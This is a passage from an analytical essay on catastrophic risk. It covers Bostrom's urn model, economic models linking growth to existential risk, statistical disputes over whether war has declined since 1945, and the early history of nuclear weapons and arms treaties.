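Sotos acknowledges that better defences would lower E, but he doubts that they can keep it at zero. If biology permits a million different attacks and each takes a year to counter, people remain vulnerable for a million years. Defenders also have to detect an outbreak, then make and distribute perhaps billions of doses before it spreads. But the million-year figure assumes that every attack needs a separate defence. Filtered air and good masks would work against many airborne germs at once, including unidentified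 ones.

Sotos suggests that short lifespans could explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) instead uses the lack of contact to derive an upper limit of about 5,000 years on a typical civilisation's lifespan. That limit depends on optimistic assumptions about how readily intelligent life appears. If it appears less often, civilisations could last much longer and astronomers could still have found none, so the lack of contact is only weak evidence for Sotos's model.

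### Drawing inventions from an urn

Sotos mostly follows one kind of technology as it spreads. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what happens as people keep inventing new kinds. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where white balls are beneficial technologies and a black ball is one that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People haven't drawn a black ball so far, but if they do, they can't uninvent the technology.

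Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing electricity through a wire between two panes of glass. In the simple model, N would rise at once from a few governments to billions of people. A tiny p would then be enough for disaster, and Bostrom doesn't expect p to reach zero. *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes him as writing that for any action, however self-defeating, "there is some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action".

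Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they sufficiently leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. A reader's *Notes* on the paper list the three features of that condition: too little preventive policing, too little global governance, and people with diverse motives. Devastation here includes the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which is far short of extinction.

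If draws from the urn are independent and one invention in a thousand is black, the chance of drawing no black balls is 37 per cent after a thousand draws and below 1 per cent after five thousand. But real inventions aren't independent. A vaccine can make a later virus less dangerous, and cheap radiation detectors would make an easily built nuclear bomb harder to use. Bostrom accepts this when he discusses vulnerabilities that one invention creates and another removes.

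But protective inventions have to arrive in time. Suppose ten inventions in the urn are deadly, each has its own antidote, and a deadly one kills everyone at once unless its antidote is already available. If the order is random, the chance that all ten antidotes come before their dangers is one in 1,024. A single invention that protects against all ten would have a one in eleven chance of coming before them all. The odds are much better if people can survive a danger for a while without an antidote, as they have with nuclear weapons.

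The urn model has no measured parameters. Nobody knows what share of the remaining balls are black, or whether any are. Counting past inventions doesn't help much, because it is unclear what counts as one draw, and the balls still in the urn may differ from those people drew with simpler tools.

### Why faster growth might lower risk

If people can survive for a while with a dangerous technology, the total risk depends partly on how long they live with it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) builds on this point. It first supposes that the hazard rate depends only on the current level of technology. Under this assumption, total risk is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time at each level without changing the hazard rate there, so it lowers total risk, just as driving quickly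 under a crumbling cliff lowers the chance of being hit by a rock.

If the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough, faster progress brings safety sooner and makes survival more likely. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain in the long run regardless of the pace of progress. Faster progress could still make it happen sooner, which matters a good deal to anyone who cares about the next few centuries.

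Stopping technological progress isn't safe in this model, because the yearly risk of catastrophe would stay above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If the century repeated enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in disaster.

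This reasoning only works if everything that affects risk speeds up together. Their counterexample closely resembles the gap argument. Suppose safety policy improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of the pace of invention, and divides the hazard by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows slowly enough, total risk is finite and people may survive, but if it speeds up beyond a certain point, total risk becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. This can happen even if the yearly hazard is always falling, because it may fall too slowly. So anyone who thinks morals and institutions improve at their own pace has good reason to fear faster technology.

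Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let policy respond. Technology, A, sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share of it, x, and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying to detect new diseases. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. α says how much the hazard rises as technology advances. If α is 1, a technology level 1 per cent higher raises the hazard by 1 per cent. β says how much it falls when people give something up. If β is 2, consuming 1 per cent less lowers the hazard by about 2 per cent.

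The authors assume that β is larger than α, so the hazard would fall if people held their consumption steady and spent everything they gained from growth on safety. The result depends on this optimistic assumption. Without it, people in the model could avoid catastrophe only by letting their consumption shrink towards zero, which the authors regard as another way for civilisation to end.

An imaginary planner chooses x to give people the best future she can, though she may give later years less weight than the present. She spends more on safety as people get richer because, as Aschenbrenner argued, extra consumption then matters less to them and they have more to lose.

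The effect of wealth on her choice depends on another number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of never having such a catastrophe. At the paper's value of 1.5, quadrupling consumption eventually halves the hazard. If γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain eventually, even with the best policy.

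Risk therefore rises and then falls. At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and the danger is small, and the hazard grows with technology. Past a certain level of wealth she starts to cut x, and the hazard begins to fall. The paper calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the idea that pollution rises and later falls as an economy grows. With the paper's chosen numbers, the hazard rises by 2 per cent a year before the turn but falls by only about 0.4 per cent a year in the long run.

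One simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks around 2049, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe from now on is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

Some of these inputs have evidence behind them. Economic growth of 2 per cent, a discount rate of 2 per cent and a γ of 1.5 are central estimates from macroeconomics, and the starting level of technology was set to match estimates of how much people value a year of life. But the studies of γ concern ordinary choices about work and investment, and their results may not apply to extinction. The hazard of 0.1 per cent is an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The values of α and β were chosen partly to make a clear illustration and to put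 the peak about a century after the start, so the peak in 2049 shouldn't count as a forecast.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to estimate β in an appendix. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think that spending $400 billion effectively over a decade would reduce that decade's risk of catastrophe from 1.85 per cent by at least 0.1 percentage points. This implies a β of at least 87, compared with 2 in the simulation. If safety is that cheap, the planner would already be buying a great deal of it. Ord put actual spending aimed specifically at existential risk at about $100 million a year in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the relevant total, since it leaves out losses from regulation and work on smaller disasters that also reduces existential risk. Still, either safety costs much more than Shulman and Thornley believe or real governments behave very differently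 from the planner. Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments do far too little.

A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early version of the paper, suggests that governments might fall short however rich they get, because fear of being conquered may lead them to spend on war and dangerous technology. The model has a single planner and so no rivals. This seems to me the most serious objection, because rivalry between states is a main reason people give for believing in the gap. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting enough policy failure could reverse their conclusion. But the gap argument is largely a claim that policy fails in just this way, so a model with an ideal planner can't refute it.

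The original version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, already found that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk rises steeply as the economy grows and returns to research diminish quickly.

### When growth only adds danger

Other economists model risk as rising with growth and leave out the shift towards safety. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on advanced artificial intelligence, the hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by the same small amount each year when consumption grows exponentially. In another version, it rises towards a fixed ceiling. The paper describes both as conservative choices, since the hazard could rise much faster.

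Even so, the risk from a slowly rising hazard accumulates. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year today and gains 0.001 percentage points annually. The chance of surviving 400 years is then 30 per cent, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about a quarter of 1 per cent. Capping the hazard only delays catastrophe, because any hazard that stays above a fixed positive level eventually produces one. Nobody fitted these assumed hazard curves to a record of extinctions. The long-run results differ from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's because the models make different assumptions about whether people buy enough safety as they get richer.

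In the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, each technological advance carries some chance of disaster when people make it, and if they survive, they are safe until the next one. Going faster brings the same risks sooner without changing their total, while stopping avoids all the later ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses a richer model by Jones in which growth competes with safety for inventors' time but isn't bad in itself.

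Faster growth raises total risk if running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, perhaps because inspectors can't watch them all. Slower growth then helps, but only up to a point. In a newer version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the safest growth rate in this case may be finite but stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. The abstract of a December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) adds that this rate "may easily be high". Nobody has measured how much of the danger comes from existing technologies and how much from inventing new ones, so the models can't be used to tell whether growth is currently above or below the safest rate.

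### Choosing what to invent first

People can also change the order in which technologies arrive. *Differential technological development* means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results concern moving faster along a fixed path of inventions. They note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering germs may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research.

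The choice of what to delay depends on guesses about several risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as people remain vulnerable, from step risks, which come with a single event. McAleese treats the creation of superhuman AI as a step risk and assumes that safe AI would remove most other dangers. He guessed that creating superhuman AI in 2022 would carry a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that each extra year of safety research would cut this by about 1 percentage point.

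A year's delay would also add a year of natural risk, which McAleese puts at 0.0001 per cent, far less than the reduction in AI risk he expects from a year of research. The difference is smaller if safe AI would remove man-made risks as well. Ord's estimates for all risks except AI total roughly 7 per cent for the century, or 0.07 per cent a year. The reduction in AI risk would still be about 15 times larger, but delay would increase total risk if a year of research cut the risk from AI by only 0.05 percentage points. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, and the value of waiting depends mostly on how fast research makes AI safer.

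It is also hard to know which technologies to favour. Knowledge of genes can help a doctor cure a disease or an attacker cause one. If Popper is right that nobody can predict future knowledge, nobody can reliably sort inventions into helpful and harmful ones decades in advance. It is easier to restrict a dangerous technology and fund defences against it once the danger has appeared, though a badly designed rule could hold back the defences too.

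The Australian Treasury lecture gives an economic reason why protective technologies may be developed after the destructive ones. A firm that builds something powerful keeps much of the profit, and a government that builds it may gain an advantage over its rivals. But much of the benefit of better disease surveillance goes to other countries and to people who aren't born yet. Unless people correct for this, N will tend to grow faster than the defences against it, even if nobody becomes less moral.

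## The statistical record of war

Models of catastrophe depend on the chance that people will use a destructive technology once they have it, which nobody has measured. The record of past wars is the closest thing to a measurement. Historians have rough estimates of war deaths for about two thousand years, during which weapons have ranged from spears to atomic bombs. If destructive power outgrows restraint, signs of it may appear in these figures. The best-known case for optimism also relies heavily on them.

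### What Pinker claims

Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) describes six declines in violence, which began at very different times.

- Raiding and feuding between tribes became rarer as people came under the rule of states, starting about five thousand years ago.
- Murder rates in Western Europe fell to between a tenth and a fiftieth of their earlier level between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century.
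- From the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, reformers campaigned against slavery, torture and cruel executions, and governments gradually abolished them.
- Great powers and developed countries stopped fighting one another after 1945. The historian John Gaddis named this the Long Peace.
- Civil wars and terrorism declined after the Cold War ended, though Pinker considers this more tentative.
- Lynching, rape, the beating of wives and children and cruelty to animals declined from about the 1950s.

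*Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker's reply to an essay by the risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb, argues that Taleb wrongly combines declines in different kinds of violence into one forecast. Pinker says these declines follow different statistical patterns, so slave auctions won't suddenly return on a massive scale, but a huge war could break out. He calls the Long Peace "a fact about the past, not a prognostication of the future", and says his book repeatedly acknowledges that major violent shocks are possible.

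Steven Pinker argues that the Long Peace since 1945 is more than luck. He cites as evidence that wars between great powers fell essentially to zero, territorial conquest all but vanished, governments cut conscription and spent a smaller share of national income on their armed forces, and developed countries stopped planning wars against one another. In 2012, he listed a Russian invasion of Europe among the wars that had probably become less likely. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. One war can't refute a claim about probabilities, but this one weakens his evidence that conquest had nearly disappeared.

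The claim of a Long Peace, with no direct war between great powers since 1945, also depends on how "great power" is defined. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so the claim holds only if China was not yet a great power.

### Why a few quiet decades say so little

A town that had 100 murders last year won't have a million this year, so a few decades of murder figures are a good guide to the trend. A few decades of figures are a less reliable guide for war deaths, because rare, very large wars account for much of the total, a pattern called a heavy-tailed distribution.

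*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) compares the sizes of wars to human heights. If Americans' heights varied as much as the sizes of wars, with the average still about 1.7 metres, some 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past these people in a line might see many tiny people in a row and conclude that Americans had become short, before reaching a giant who greatly raised the average.

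In Clauset's model of large wars between states, the chance that a war kills more than x people is proportional to x^(−0.53). Raising the threshold tenfold therefore makes wars that exceed it only about 3.4 times as rare. If wars are grouped into classes, each ten times deadlier than the last, each class kills about three times as many people in total as the class below it, despite containing fewer wars. The average death toll over any period therefore depends mostly on whether it includes one of the largest wars.

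*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) analyses 570 wars from 1816 to 2007. They averaged about 80,000 battle deaths each, but fewer than one in eleven exceeded that average, and the Second World War alone accounts for roughly a third of the dead.

If a war on the scale of the Second World War comes once a century on average, the chance of none in the 81 years after 1945 is about 44 per cent. If such wars became five times rarer in 1945, the chance is 85 per cent. The absence of such a war since 1945 therefore favours the view that they became rarer, but by a factor of less than two.

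### Two thousand years of conflict

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Most are wars, but the list also includes mass killing under Stalin and Mao. Many of the older death tolls are doubtful. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China supposedly killed 13 million people, but Cirillo and Taleb think the true number could be ten times smaller. They therefore repeated their analysis on 100,000 samples, randomly removing up to a tenth of the larger conflicts, and found an extremely heavy tail in more than 99 per cent of them.

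The distribution of war deaths has such a heavy tail that a standard fit implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb avoided this by converting the deaths to a scale with no upper limit, fitting the tail there and converting the result back. They also scaled up the death tolls of old wars to match today's population. Recorded conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths after this adjustment killed an average of 17.7 million people, but the estimated true average is 36.9 million. The record understates the danger because the largest wars are so rare that two thousand years may not include one.

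They then measured the time between large conflicts. Without adjusting death tolls for population, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and those with at least 10 million came 133 years apart. The gaps varied widely. At a steady rate of one per 93 years, there is about an even chance of going sixty years without a conflict of 5 million deaths. In his later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb gives an average wait of 136 years for a conflict with 10 million deaths and concludes that seventy years of Long Peace reveal little about the chance of a third world war.

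Cirillo and Taleb also looked for a trend in the conflicts since 1500, for which the records are better. The timing of the large conflicts fitted a Poisson process, in which events happen at random at a constant average rate. A long gap in such a process doesn't change the chance of another event next year.

They write that the data neither support nor contradict a structural change in violence, which follows from their results. Later they write that humanity has shown itself to be "as violent as usual" over the last 500 years, which doesn't follow, because data that can't reveal a change can't rule one out either.

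The economist Michael Spagat made a similar objection in *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (Sense About Science USA, 2015). He imagines that the rate of wars with 10 million deaths fell in 1945 from one per century to one per five centuries. Anyone who looked only at the dates and sizes of wars would need hundreds of years to notice the change. Even if no such war happened again, about 300 years would have to pass before a gap that long had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring at the old rate.

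Spagat also finds it bold to assume that one unchanging process produced the wars of Roman legions, Swiss pikemen and nuclear powers. He prefers to consider other evidence too, such as the spread of democracy and trade. That seems reasonable, although a forecast that relies on democracy and trade has to allow for their possible decline. In a joint reply the next year, Spagat and Pinker argued that nobody can infer an unchanged pattern without directly comparing the periods before and after the Second World War, according to Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*.

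In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb tried to test the drop in war deaths after 1945. He started from the Second World War, which killed the equivalent of 227 million people in today's population, then simulated many random sequences of later conflicts and fitted a straight line to each. The line for the real data falls by about 156,000 deaths per conflict, but the slopes of the simulated lines had a standard deviation of about 404,000, so he dismissed the real drop as noise.

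Taleb's test could hardly have given any other result, since it would have classed the decline as noise even if all of the roughly 206 later conflicts had killed nobody. In that case the line would have fallen by only about 32,000 deaths per conflict, because one high point at the start barely tilts a line through 200 others. The real line is steeper because deaths in the later conflicts were concentrated towards the start.

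### Wars between states since 1823

Clauset used a shorter but more reliable record, the Correlates of War project's list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He tested a model by the British meteorologist and pacifist Lewis Fry Richardson, in which wars begin at a constant average rate and their sizes follow a fixed power law like the one for the imaginary heights. This makes the process stationary. The real wars fit the model well, although the power law holds only above about 7,000 deaths.

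Clauset then asked whether the Long Peace would be surprising in such a world. He defined a large war as one in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. States began ten of these between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He kept the real starting dates, gave each war a size drawn at random from the actual list, and repeated this many times. Of these simulated histories, 62 per cent contained a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars, and 11 per cent contained a burst like the one from 1914 to 1939.

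A peace like this one is therefore unremarkable *somewhere* in a record of nearly two centuries, but Pinker's claim concerns the years after 1945 in particular. If 24 large wars were spread at random over 181 years, a 64-year period chosen in advance would contain about 8.5 of them on average and would have about a 10 per cent chance of containing five or fewer. That is still weak evidence of a change, but it is much less favourable to the stationary model than 62 per cent.

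Clauset also calculated how long the peace would have to last to count as a real change by the usual 5 per cent standard. If large wars kept occurring once every 12.8 years, it would take about a hundred years after 2003. With no large wars, it would take only a few decades less. Russia's war in Ukraine has already ruled out the second scenario.

He infers that the process behind wars can't have changed dramatically in 1945. But in his data, large wars occurred once every 6.2 years before 1940 and half as often afterwards. If the underlying rate did halve, the change saved many lives, yet his test couldn't confirm it. He acknowledges that with so few large wars, any test has little power to detect a change.

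### Searching for a break

Other researchers have asked when the pattern changed, if it did. Fagan and colleagues listed wars in the order they began and used an algorithm to divide the list where the distribution of deaths seemed to change, instead of choosing a date in advance. The algorithm penalises each extra division, because more divisions would otherwise always fit the data better. They first tested the method on artificial data with known breaks. One penalty usually located breaks well but produced many false ones when there were none, so they paired it with another that was better at recognising unchanged data. They trusted a break most when both penalties produced it.

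They applied this to two datasets of wars within and between states. Whether or not they adjusted for world population, they found breaks near 1910 and 1950, and others in the 1830s and around 1994. They found no break for wars in which no state took part, which suggests that the method doesn't produce breaks automatically.

The breaks near 1910 and 1950 are good evidence that the world wars belonged to an unusually violent period. They are weaker evidence that people have since become more peaceful than they were in the nineteenth century, because a return to earlier levels of violence would also produce a break near 1950. The method uses the order of wars but not the time between them, so it can detect wars becoming smaller but not rarer. The researchers also did not look for gradual change, which is how many people picture moral progress.

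Van Weezel used a simpler test. For each threshold of war size, such as 100,000 battle deaths, he estimated the proportion of wars before a given year that were at least that large, then estimated it again with the later wars added. He calculated the probability that the second proportion was lower and averaged it over all the thresholds. He repeated this for every year from 1859 to 1970 and treated an average above 66 per cent as a likely decline.

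The probability never rose above 37 per cent for raw battle deaths. For deaths as a share of world population, it exceeded 66 per cent from 1940 onwards and was highest for 1947. After 1946, wars of most sizes, measured relative to world population, were only about half as common as the earlier record would suggest.

His test probably understates any change, because it compares the earlier wars with all wars combined rather than with only the later ones. The average for raw deaths also includes the smallest size, 1,000 deaths, which can't show a decline because every war in the dataset reaches it by definition.

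In *Only the Dead* (2019), the American political scientist Bear Braumoeller compared how often states used force with the number of pairs of states that could plausibly have fought, since more countries have more opportunities to fight. By this measure, he found no general decline over the last two centuries. Conflict was especially frequent during the Cold War and became much less frequent only when it ended. He also found no sign that wars had become less deadly once they began. He attributed spells of peace largely to international orders, such as the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe, whose members avoid fighting one another but may clash with outsiders.

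Braumoeller's results count against the view that a general decline in war began in 1945. But he does find a drop at the end of the Cold War, which is close in time to the break Fagan and colleagues find around 1994 and to the decline in civil war that Pinker considered tentative.

### Why the studies disagree

The researchers partly disagree because they measured different things.

| Study | Conflicts | Measure of size | Result |
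|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb | 565 wars and mass killings | Deaths, with and without scaling for population | No trend found |
| Clauset | 95 wars between states | Battle deaths | Consistent with no change |
| Fagan and colleagues | Wars within and between states | Battle deaths, with and without scaling for population | Changes near 1910 and 1950, and in the 1830s and 1994 |
| van Weezel | 570 wars within and between states | Battle deaths, with and without scaling for population | Likely decline after 1947, but only per person |

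The world's population has roughly tripled since 1950, so a war that kills the same number of people now kills a much smaller share of humanity. Pinker prefers to measure war deaths as a share of population because this is closer to an individual's risk of dying. Cirillo and Taleb quote the psychologist Robert Epstein's objection that, on this reasoning, Pinker should be satisfied if two million people die in war in a year when the world has nine billion. Clauset adds that dividing by world population assumes that a baby boom in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. He says population has grown so fast that this adjustment nearly always produces an apparent decline.

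War deaths depend on population, though perhaps not in direct proportion. In *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, Oka, Kissel and colleagues argue that large societies send a smaller share of their people to fight because armies are hard to feed, train and equip, not because their members are more peaceful. Across 295 societies, the number of fighters rose with population to the power of 0.86, so a society ten times larger had only about seven times as many fighters. But larger forces suffered more deaths per fighter. After allowing for scale, the researchers found no difference between small societies and states in how many people they commit to war or in how deadly their fighting is.

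In the two world wars, a country's deaths rose with its population to the power of 0.82. A country ten times larger would lose about 6.6 times as many people, so its death rate would be about a third lower. However, the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.03, so deaths may be proportional to population. Oka and colleagues found no relationship between population and deaths in smaller American and British conflicts. Science News' *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time* describes a related study by Falk and Hildebolt, who compared chimpanzee communities, societies without states and countries in the world wars. Pinker replied that life was still far more dangerous for the average person in a society without a state.

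If large societies lose a smaller share of their people to war for logistical reasons, their people are safer, but that safety is poor evidence of moral development. The share killed is still a better measure of extinction risk than the number killed, since a war that killed 200 million people would have wiped out nearly everyone in the third century but would kill about one person in forty today.

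Clauset left out civil wars because they have different causes and are usually smaller. Van Weezel included them because they have become more common and he saw no theoretical reason to separate them from wars between states. Excluding civil wars omits an increasingly common kind of war. But if they are included and small civil wars make up a growing share of all wars, the typical war in the data will be smaller even if neither kind has changed.

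Counting only battle deaths can matter even more. The usual estimate for the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China is at least 20 million dead. The Correlates of War dataset records about 111,000 battle deaths, and only for the rebellion's second phase. The rebellion therefore looks like one of the worst events in history if a researcher counts famine, disease and massacre, but like an ordinary large war if they don't.

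Pinker's main claim is about wars between great powers, whereas Cirillo and Taleb studied death tolls. Between 1815 and 1945, great powers fought one another in at least six wars: the Crimean War, France against Austria in 1859, Austria against Prussia in 1866, France against Prussia in 1870, and the two world wars. That is about one every 22 years. If such wars happened at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 81 years after 1945 would be about 2 per cent. If the count starts after the Korean War, the chance is about 3 per cent.

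This calculation is rough because four of the six wars fell within eighteen years, and clustered wars leave longer gaps than evenly spread ones. But the longest gap before 1945 was 43 years, so 73 or 81 years without such a war is quite strong evidence that war between great powers has become less likely, though not that it would kill fewer people.

Starting the count just after a terrible war makes it easy to find a peaceful period. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, compares the Long Peace to shooting at a barn and then painting a target around the holes. It quotes a nineteenth-century writer who marvelled that his country had lately "remained at peace for nearly forty years". Pinker answers that scholars noticed the Long Peace decades ago and that it has continued since. This is a fair reply, but Gaddis named the Long Peace in 1986, so the pattern has been tested for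 only 40 years. If wars on the scale of the Second World War happen once a century on average, the chance of none in 40 years is 67 per cent.

More years of peace would only slowly improve estimates of the chance of a huge war. Researchers may learn faster by studying how wars grow, since there are many small wars and few very large ones. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) examines whether wars become large by lasting longer or by intensifying, and how likely the fighting is to escalate from one year to the next. Good answers would help forecasters improve their estimates without waiting centuries for more examples.

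### The figures for 2025

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden counts deaths in organised violence each year. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) reports that the program counted about 244,600 deaths in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024. States took part in 65 conflicts, the most since the data began in 1946. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports that the number of conflicts between states rose from four to eight, also a record, including fighting between India and Pakistan and between Iran and Israel.

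Rustad reports about 153,000 deaths in conflicts involving states in 2025 and ranks the year as the third most violent since the Cold War. Thirteen of these conflicts were wars, meaning they caused at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year, and Russia's war in Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people, as reported in bianet's *Devletler arası çatışmalar 1946’dan bu yana en yüksek seviyede*. Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, reports about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence, in which armed groups or governments attack civilians. This was more than five times the 2024 figure, largely because of massacres in Sudan. Deaths in fighting between groups such as drug cartels fell to about 14,500, the lowest since 2013.

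The number of conflicts can be at a record high when the risk of dying in one is not, because there are far more countries than in 1946 and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts a conflict once it causes 25 battle deaths in a year. The deaths it recorded in 2025 amount to about 3 per 100,000 people worldwide. The Second World War killed roughly 500 per 100,000 in an average year, based on Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of 73 million deaths, though their total includes some deaths that Uppsala would leave out.

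The new figures are strong evidence against the idea that conflict has kept declining since the end of the Cold War, a decline Pinker rightly called tentative. They are weaker evidence against the Long Peace, because great powers have still not fought one another directly. But even a few conflicts between states could threaten that peace, since any of them could draw in larger powers.

### Deaths and the capacity to kill

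These researchers all counted deaths, whereas the gap argument concerns how many people could die, and the two can change quite differently. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the deadliest conflict in history relative to population was the Three Kingdoms period in third-century China, which killed about 19 per cent of the people in the world. The Second World War, fought with bombers, tanks and two atomic bombs, killed about 3 per cent. The Chinese figure is very uncertain and covers decades of war, but even a quarter of it would exceed the share for the Second World War. Wars fought with swords can evidently kill as large a share of the population as wars fought with aircraft, if they last long enough and cause enough famine.

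Death counts can also fall without people becoming more restrained. Van Weezel mentions the suggestion that better military medicine explains part of the apparent decline, because wounded soldiers who would once have died now survive. In that case, technology lowered the count, and the violence may have stayed the same.

Pinker accepts that wars between great powers became steadily more destructive from 1500 to 1945. This trend is what we would expect if moral development lagged behind technology, and anyone who doubts that it lagged has to explain why the trend should not resume. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since the two bombs dropped in 1945. Clauset calls it a profound mystery that the number and size of wars look so stable over two centuries while population, technology and the methods of war changed enormously. The casualty figures fit at least two explanations. Restraint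 may have grown roughly in step with destructive power, or states may never have used most of the power they acquired, for reasons that may not last.

Cirillo and Taleb say that people now have the technology to kill everyone. They point out that a war involving ancient Rome could not have reached Australia, while a war in the Middle East today could spread across the world. Yet in their statistics they treat the whole world's population as the upper limit for every war since AD 1, even though no Roman army could have killed nearly that many people. A single distribution fitted to two thousand years may understate the risk of the worst wars if the largest possible war has grown, or overstate it if fear of those wars makes governments more careful.

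Suppose that since 1945 there has been a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people. The chance of reaching 2026 without one would be 67 per cent. The expected toll would be 5 million deaths a year, about twenty times the number that the Uppsala researchers recorded for 2025, but no dataset would include any of those deaths unless the war happened.

Pinker and Taleb are closer on this point than their quarrel suggests. Pinker writes that wars may have become less likely while the worst imaginable war has become more damaging, so whether the world is safer is a matter of semantics. He also thinks an all-out nuclear war was more likely at the height of the Cold War than it has been since. He may be right, but nobody died in a nuclear attack in either period, so the evidence has to come from arsenals and near misses rather than casualty records.

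## Historical cases: nuclear weapons, slavery, animal farming and the ozone layer

The history of a particular technology can show roughly when people gained a dangerous capacity and when they began to restrain it, which casualty figures don't show. Nuclear weapons are the obvious case for the gap argument. Slavery, animal farming and the damage to the ozone layer are useful comparisons because in each case technology enlarged a harm that some people later tried to stop. The same questions apply to all of them: how fast capacity grew, how morals and institutions responded, how long that took, and whether someone who extrapolated beforehand would have been misled.

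### The jump in explosive power

By 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. The best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by 1945 and about 5 million times as powerful by 1960, according to Grace (2015) in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates how many years of earlier progress the jump in explosive power in 1945 represented, assuming that earlier progress was exponential. Gunpowder is about half as powerful as TNT, and the best explosive of 1942 was a little under twice as powerful as TNT, so explosives had improved less than fourfold in eleven centuries. The first atomic bombs improved on the best earlier explosives by a factor of about 2,500. At the old rate, that would have taken around 7,000 years. Other assumptions about the earlier trend still give more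 than 3,000 years.

The cost of an explosion didn't change as abruptly. AI Impacts estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,500 for TNT. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the figure to about $111,000. These numbers are rough, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of an ordinary bomb, but they don't show a sudden drop in cost.

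The atomic bomb also did not immediately let people kill on a new scale. In March 1945, American aircraft killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night with ordinary incendiaries, a toll similar to Hiroshima's. By the end of its 1946 tests, the United States had built nine atomic bombs with a combined power of about 180,000 tons of TNT, and it had already detonated five of them. The Allies had dropped more than 3 million tons of ordinary bombs during the war.

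A forecaster in 1940 who extrapolated the power of explosives would therefore have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Extrapolating the cost of destroying a city would have worked fairly well for several more years. The capacity to destroy a civilisation came later, as governments developed hydrogen bombs and built thousands of warheads, so people had some time to respond.

### Arsenals and treaties

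Governments were slow to agree on limits to nuclear weapons. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima, the two countries and Britain agreed to stop testing bombs in the atmosphere. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, almost 23 years after Hiroshima, and took effect on 5 March 1970 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Under the treaty, most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the existing nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. By 1968 the nuclear powers already had nearly 40,000 warheads.

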